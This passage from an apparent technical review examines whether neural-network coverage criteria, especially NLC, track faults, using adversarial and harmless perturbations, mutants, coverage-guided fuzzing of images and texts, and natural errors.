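Only NLC met this expectation in all six cases. DSC met it once, and NBC and SNAC never did. On ResNet-50, the 1,000 CW images raised NBC by 3.33 percentage points, while the full test set did not raise it. With PGD, NBC and SNAC had the opposite problem and stayed at zero. Yuan and colleagues concluded that NBC, SNAC and DSC respond to the dissimilarity an attack creates, not to faults.

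That conclusion is reasonable for NBC with CW. It is much less clear that NLC passed for the right reason, because the perturbed suites had a tenth as many images as the test set and scored between 3% and 19% as high. If NLC had grown in proportion to the number of images, as it roughly did for most of the noisy copies, 10,000 perturbed images would have scored about 2.0 for PGD and 1.3 for CW on ResNet-50, both above the test set's 1.03. The PGD score would also have exceeded the test set's on VGG-16 and roughly equalled it on MobileNet-V2. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that the result depends on the unequal sizes. A control with equal numbers of perturbed and unperturbed images would have shown whether it does.

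### Edge cases and mutants

Kim and colleagues object to the expected orders. They argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties, in ordinary software as well as in neural networks. A single test may crash a program while executing very little of it, and a comprehensive suite of normal cases can execute most of the program without triggering an error. A suite of only edge cases may likewise find many faults but cover little, in which case a criterion that scored it below the ordinary test set would be working correctly.

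They also reject the assumption that harmless perturbations make weak tests. Such perturbations push an image towards the network's decision boundary, where its answer changes. If developers later retrain the network, its answers are most likely to change on these images, so they could be useful regression tests.

Kim and colleagues used mutants, which are copies of a model with artificial faults. They produced 101 mutants for CIFAR-10 with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes. A test suite "kills" a mutant if the suite's results reveal the fault. The original test set killed 44 mutants, and a perturbed version that kept the original predictions killed 46.

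A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the perturbed images were better. Both suites ran on the same 101 mutants, so only the mutants that one suite killed and the other missed matter for the comparison. In the best case for the perturbed set, it killed every mutant that the test set killed plus two more. Even then, chance alone would give both of those extra mutants to one suite or the other half of the time. If the suites disagreed on more mutants, the evidence would be weaker still.

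Kim and colleagues needed only a counterexample, however, and the near tie provides one. If perturbed images kill about as many mutants as the originals, nobody can assume that they are worse tests. Yuan and colleagues compared 1,000 perturbed images with 10,000 originals, while Kim and colleagues describe perturbing the test set and don't mention reducing it. The experiment therefore leaves Yuan and colleagues' exact claim open. Kim and colleagues also report no NLC scores for the two suites, so the experiment doesn't show whether NLC tracks faults.

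Researchers could use mutants to test that directly. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on many types of fault, ideally real ones that developers have encountered, but no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists yet. Theory is of little help in comparing criteria. One criterion subsumes another if every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but most criteria for neural networks probably can't be ranked this way. Even in ordinary software, a criterion that subsumes another is not guaranteed to find more faults.

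### Adversarial and harmless changes to text

Ren and colleagues ran the comparison with equal numbers on transformer language models. They made two altered versions of their suite of 5,000 correctly classified texts, one with small changes to characters or words that left the model's answer unchanged, and one in which an attack altered the texts until the answer changed. For example, in a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped it.

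They used three attacks for classification: DeepWordBug, which alters characters, TextFooler, which replaces words, and TextBugger, which does both. They used Seq2Sick and Morpheus for translation and summarisation. They then added each altered suite to the originals and measured how much coverage changed.

Adversarial texts raised most scores considerably. On Llama-2, for example, NBC rose from 45.0% to between 61.6% and 67.5%. But harmless changes raised scores almost as much. Averaged over all criteria and models, adversarial texts added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than harmless ones. The study's summary gives the difference as 0.32% and its results section as 0.28%, while the printed changes average 0.23. All three figures mix percentages with NLC, which isn't a percentage, but by any of them, nearly all of the increase comes from adding new texts rather than from the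 errors in them.

The difference was small but often statistically reliable. The team repeated each comparison on five subsamples and tested whether adversarial texts raised the score more than harmless ones. SNAC and causality-aware coverage passed at the usual 5% level for all three types of model. Leaving out cases in which coverage had no room to change, the criteria other than NLC passed 16 of 20 tests. Neither version of NLC passed any:

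| Criterion | Type of model | Change with harmless texts | Change with adversarial texts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NLC | Decoder | −0.019 | −0.013 | 0.248 |
| Plain NLC | Encoder | −0.007 | −0.013 | 0.315 |
| Plain NLC | Encoder-decoder | −0.033 | −0.028 | 0.622 |
| NLC+ | Decoder | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.823 |
| NLC+ | Encoder | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.588 |
| NLC+ | Encoder-decoder | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.622 |

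A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if adversarial texts had no greater effect than harmless ones, so values this high provide no evidence of a link with errors. Five runs are too few to rule out a weak link. Plain NLC also fell with harmless texts, because altered copies of existing texts mostly produce activation vectors close to those of texts already in the suite.

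NLC+ was erratic, falling in 4 of 13 cases when the team added adversarial texts. A score that can only increase shouldn't fall if the new texts are processed after the old ones, so the team may have mixed the two sets or used a rule that allows the score to fall, as the Frobenius version does. Ren and colleagues attribute the unstable results to the order of the inputs.

These results may differ from the large increases that PGD caused on images because the alterations differ. PGD changes many pixels at once and drives neurons beyond the range seen in training, as NBC and SNAC show. A text attack may change only a few letters, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes the effect. Both sets of results are consistent with NLC measuring how far an alteration moves the activations, whether or not the network's answer changes.

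### Using NLC to guide a fuzzer

A coverage score might help a fuzzer choose which inputs to develop further, even if it is a poor guide to the quality of a finished suite. Yuan and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, starting from 1,000 test images. In each round, the fuzzer picked an image and tried up to 50 random alterations, such as rotating it, blurring it or changing its brightness or style. The first result that raised coverage and passed a validity check joined the pool for later rounds. An image was valid if fewer than 20% of its pixels had changed, or if no pixel had changed by more than 40% of the full range. The run ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours.

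A "fault" here is an output image that the network gets wrong. The table gives the number of faults, the number of outputs and the fault rate for random mutation and six of the criteria.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10: faults / outputs | Rate | ImageNet: faults / outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 4,730 / 10,000 | 47% | 6,448 / 10,000 | 64% |
| NC | 1,063 / 1,817 | 59% | 3,309 / 4,157 | 80% |
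| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 64% | 7,190 / 10,000 | 72% |
| Cluster coverage | 37 / 52 | 71% | 7,902 / 10,000 | 79% |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 73 / 93 | 78% | 7,246 / 10,000 | 72% |
| DSC | 743 / 889 | 84% | 24 / 31 | 77% |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 87% | 9,975 / 10,000 | 99.8% |

NLC found the most faults on both datasets, but the counts exaggerate some of the differences. On CIFAR-10, it found almost 12 times as many faults as DSC, though its fault rate was less than four percentage points higher. DSC found fewer mainly because it was slow. It took 432.5 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while NLC took 4.4. Speed matters when testing time is limited, but it is not a measure of how well a score identifies promising images.

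Comparisons between criteria that produced similar numbers of outputs are fairer. NLC's fault rate was 23 percentage points higher than top-k patterns' on CIFAR-10 and 21 points higher than cluster coverage's on ImageNet. Since the validity check and the alterations were the same for all three criteria, this is good evidence that NLC guides a fuzzer better than the other two, at least on this network.

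The comparison with random mutation is harder to interpret, because the random baseline skipped both the coverage and validity checks. It kept the first alteration it tried, while the guided fuzzers had up to 50 attempts per round. Without the validity check, random mutation could keep badly distorted images, which would tend to expose more errors but look less natural. The validity check may also have changed the mix of alterations, since rotating or shifting a picture usually changes most of its pixels. Every criterion that produced output had a higher fault rate than random mutation, so some of the gain may come from the procedure they shared. A random fuzzer with the validity check would have isolated the effect of coverage. Kim and colleagues, who criticise the other experiments, call this one properly designed.

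Fuzzing guided by KMNC produced no outputs on either dataset. Yuan and colleagues explain that normalisation concentrates activations in certain regions, which makes it hard for a random alteration to reach an uncovered one. But in their diversity experiment, noisy copies raised KMNC sharply on the same CIFAR-10 network. These two results are hard to reconcile, so anyone using the fuzzing results to dismiss KMNC should first repeat the fuzzing run.

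### How natural and how varied the faults were

For naturalness, the team used FID and the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier gives confident answers for individual images and varied answers across the set. NLC had the best result on both measures and both datasets:

- On CIFAR-10, its FID was 167.87, compared with 185.59 for random mutation, and its Inception Score was 5.61, compared with 5.08.
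- On ImageNet, its FID was 98.87, compared with 131.85, and its Inception Score was 8.14, compared with 8.05.

NLC's lead over random mutation is probably due in large part to the validity check. On ImageNet, NC had an FID of 99.35, almost the same as NLC's, and three other criteria scored between 99 and 102. NBC and SNAC scored very poorly, but we can conclude little from their scores because each criterion produced no more than ten images per dataset.

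The faults found with NLC were also more varied than those found with random mutation. On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers included all ten classes with both methods, but they were more evenly spread with NLC (0.97 versus 0.75 on an entropy scale where 1 is perfectly even). On ImageNet, they included 732 of the 1,000 classes with NLC and 595 with random mutation. However, larger sets of faults tend to include more classes. NC reached 672 classes with a third as many faults as NLC, and its faults were spread slightly more evenly (0.91 versus 0.88).

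Ten thousand outputs from 1,000 starting images also cannot all be independent discoveries. The fuzzer builds new images on earlier ones, so many of the errors may share a cause, which is why Aghababaeyan and colleagues call comparisons of raw misprediction counts highly misleading. The practice is still common. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies of test generation that report the number or share of error-revealing inputs, and three that count the starting inputs that led to those errors.

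Since the last layer dominates the score, NLC may mainly have favored images with extreme class scores. Running a fuzzer guided only by the variance of those class scores would show whether the other layers contributed anything. The choice of criterion may also matter less for other goals. *FuzzInsight* (2026) found that fuzzing for one criterion usually raises others, and that these gains are broadly similar whichever criterion guides the search, though the computation required varies widely.

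### Guided generation of texts

Ren and colleagues tested guided generation on language models, but only with NC, NBC and SNAC, which need the least computation, so their results concern coverage guidance in general and not NLC. They started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 more by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They queued an altered text for further changes if it raised coverage but did not fool the model.

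| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Drop in BLEU on generation tasks | Reported time, classification | Reported time, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 1,589 | 7.11% | Not given | Not given |
| NC | 1,604 | 7.56% | 97 s | 2,146 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 7.94% | 115 s | 2,990 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 7.61% | 157 s | 3,842 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 10.65% | 265 s | 7,702 s |

BLEU measures how closely a generated text matches a reference text, so a larger drop means that the altered inputs did more damage. The share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% with random mutation to 20.45% with all three criteria, which is 29% more adversarial texts. The study's abstract correctly gives the increase as 4.56 percentage points, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which does not match any of the results. NC alone found only 15 more adversarial texts than random mutation, a difference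 that chance could easily produce.

Ren and colleagues' combined rule kept a text if any of the three scores (NC, NBC or SNAC) rose. SNAC is the upper half of NBC, so every text that raises SNAC also raises NBC, and the rule amounts to using NC and NBC. Ren and colleagues attribute the combined result to the three criteria capturing complementary behaviour, but this can't be true of NBC and SNAC under this rule.

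As with TensorFuzz, some of the gain may instead come from building on earlier alterations, because a looser rule keeps more altered texts. Keeping the same number of altered texts at random would test this. Few studies try to isolate the effect of guidance. Guo and colleagues list eight that examined it.

### What is known about natural errors

None of these experiments shows whether NLC rises with natural errors. The CIFAR-10 test set contains some, but Yuan and colleagues did not vary their number. Ren and colleagues excluded them by starting only with texts the models classified correctly.

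Some studies have evaluated the older criteria on faults other than adversarial examples, so Kim and colleagues overstate when they write that work on coverage has done little or nothing of the kind. *NPC* replaced some of the images in a suite with the same number of natural errors and found that NC and KMNC rose as the errors increased. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better in most cases but did not respond at all on AlexNet. Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted distinct faults in random suites and found almost no relation between coverage and the number of faults. Replacing correctly classified images with errors, as *NPC* did, creates much larger contrasts between suites than drawing them at random.

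Guo and colleagues report that surprise adequacy was better than neuron counts at finding errors on inputs that resemble the training data, in a study that appears to be *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The survey also concludes that coverage often correlates only weakly with error detection and is less effective than methods based on the model's uncertainty.

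No one seems to have published an independent test of NLC on natural errors. Ren and colleagues write that earlier evaluations had not included NLC or causality-aware coverage. It would be simple to run such a test by adding the plain and increase-only scores to Aghababaeyan and colleagues' comparison of random suites.

There is some reason to expect a weak or even negative relationship between NLC and faults. Networks often make natural errors on images they classify with low confidence, and the class scores for such images tend to be close together. High-confidence classifications produce more extreme scores and so add more to the last layer's variance, which makes up most of NLC. A test suite full of low-confidence images could therefore score lower than one full of easy images. Selecting low-confidence inputs worked better than manifold coverage in Byun and colleagues' tests, but a tester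 who maximised NLC might avoid those inputs.
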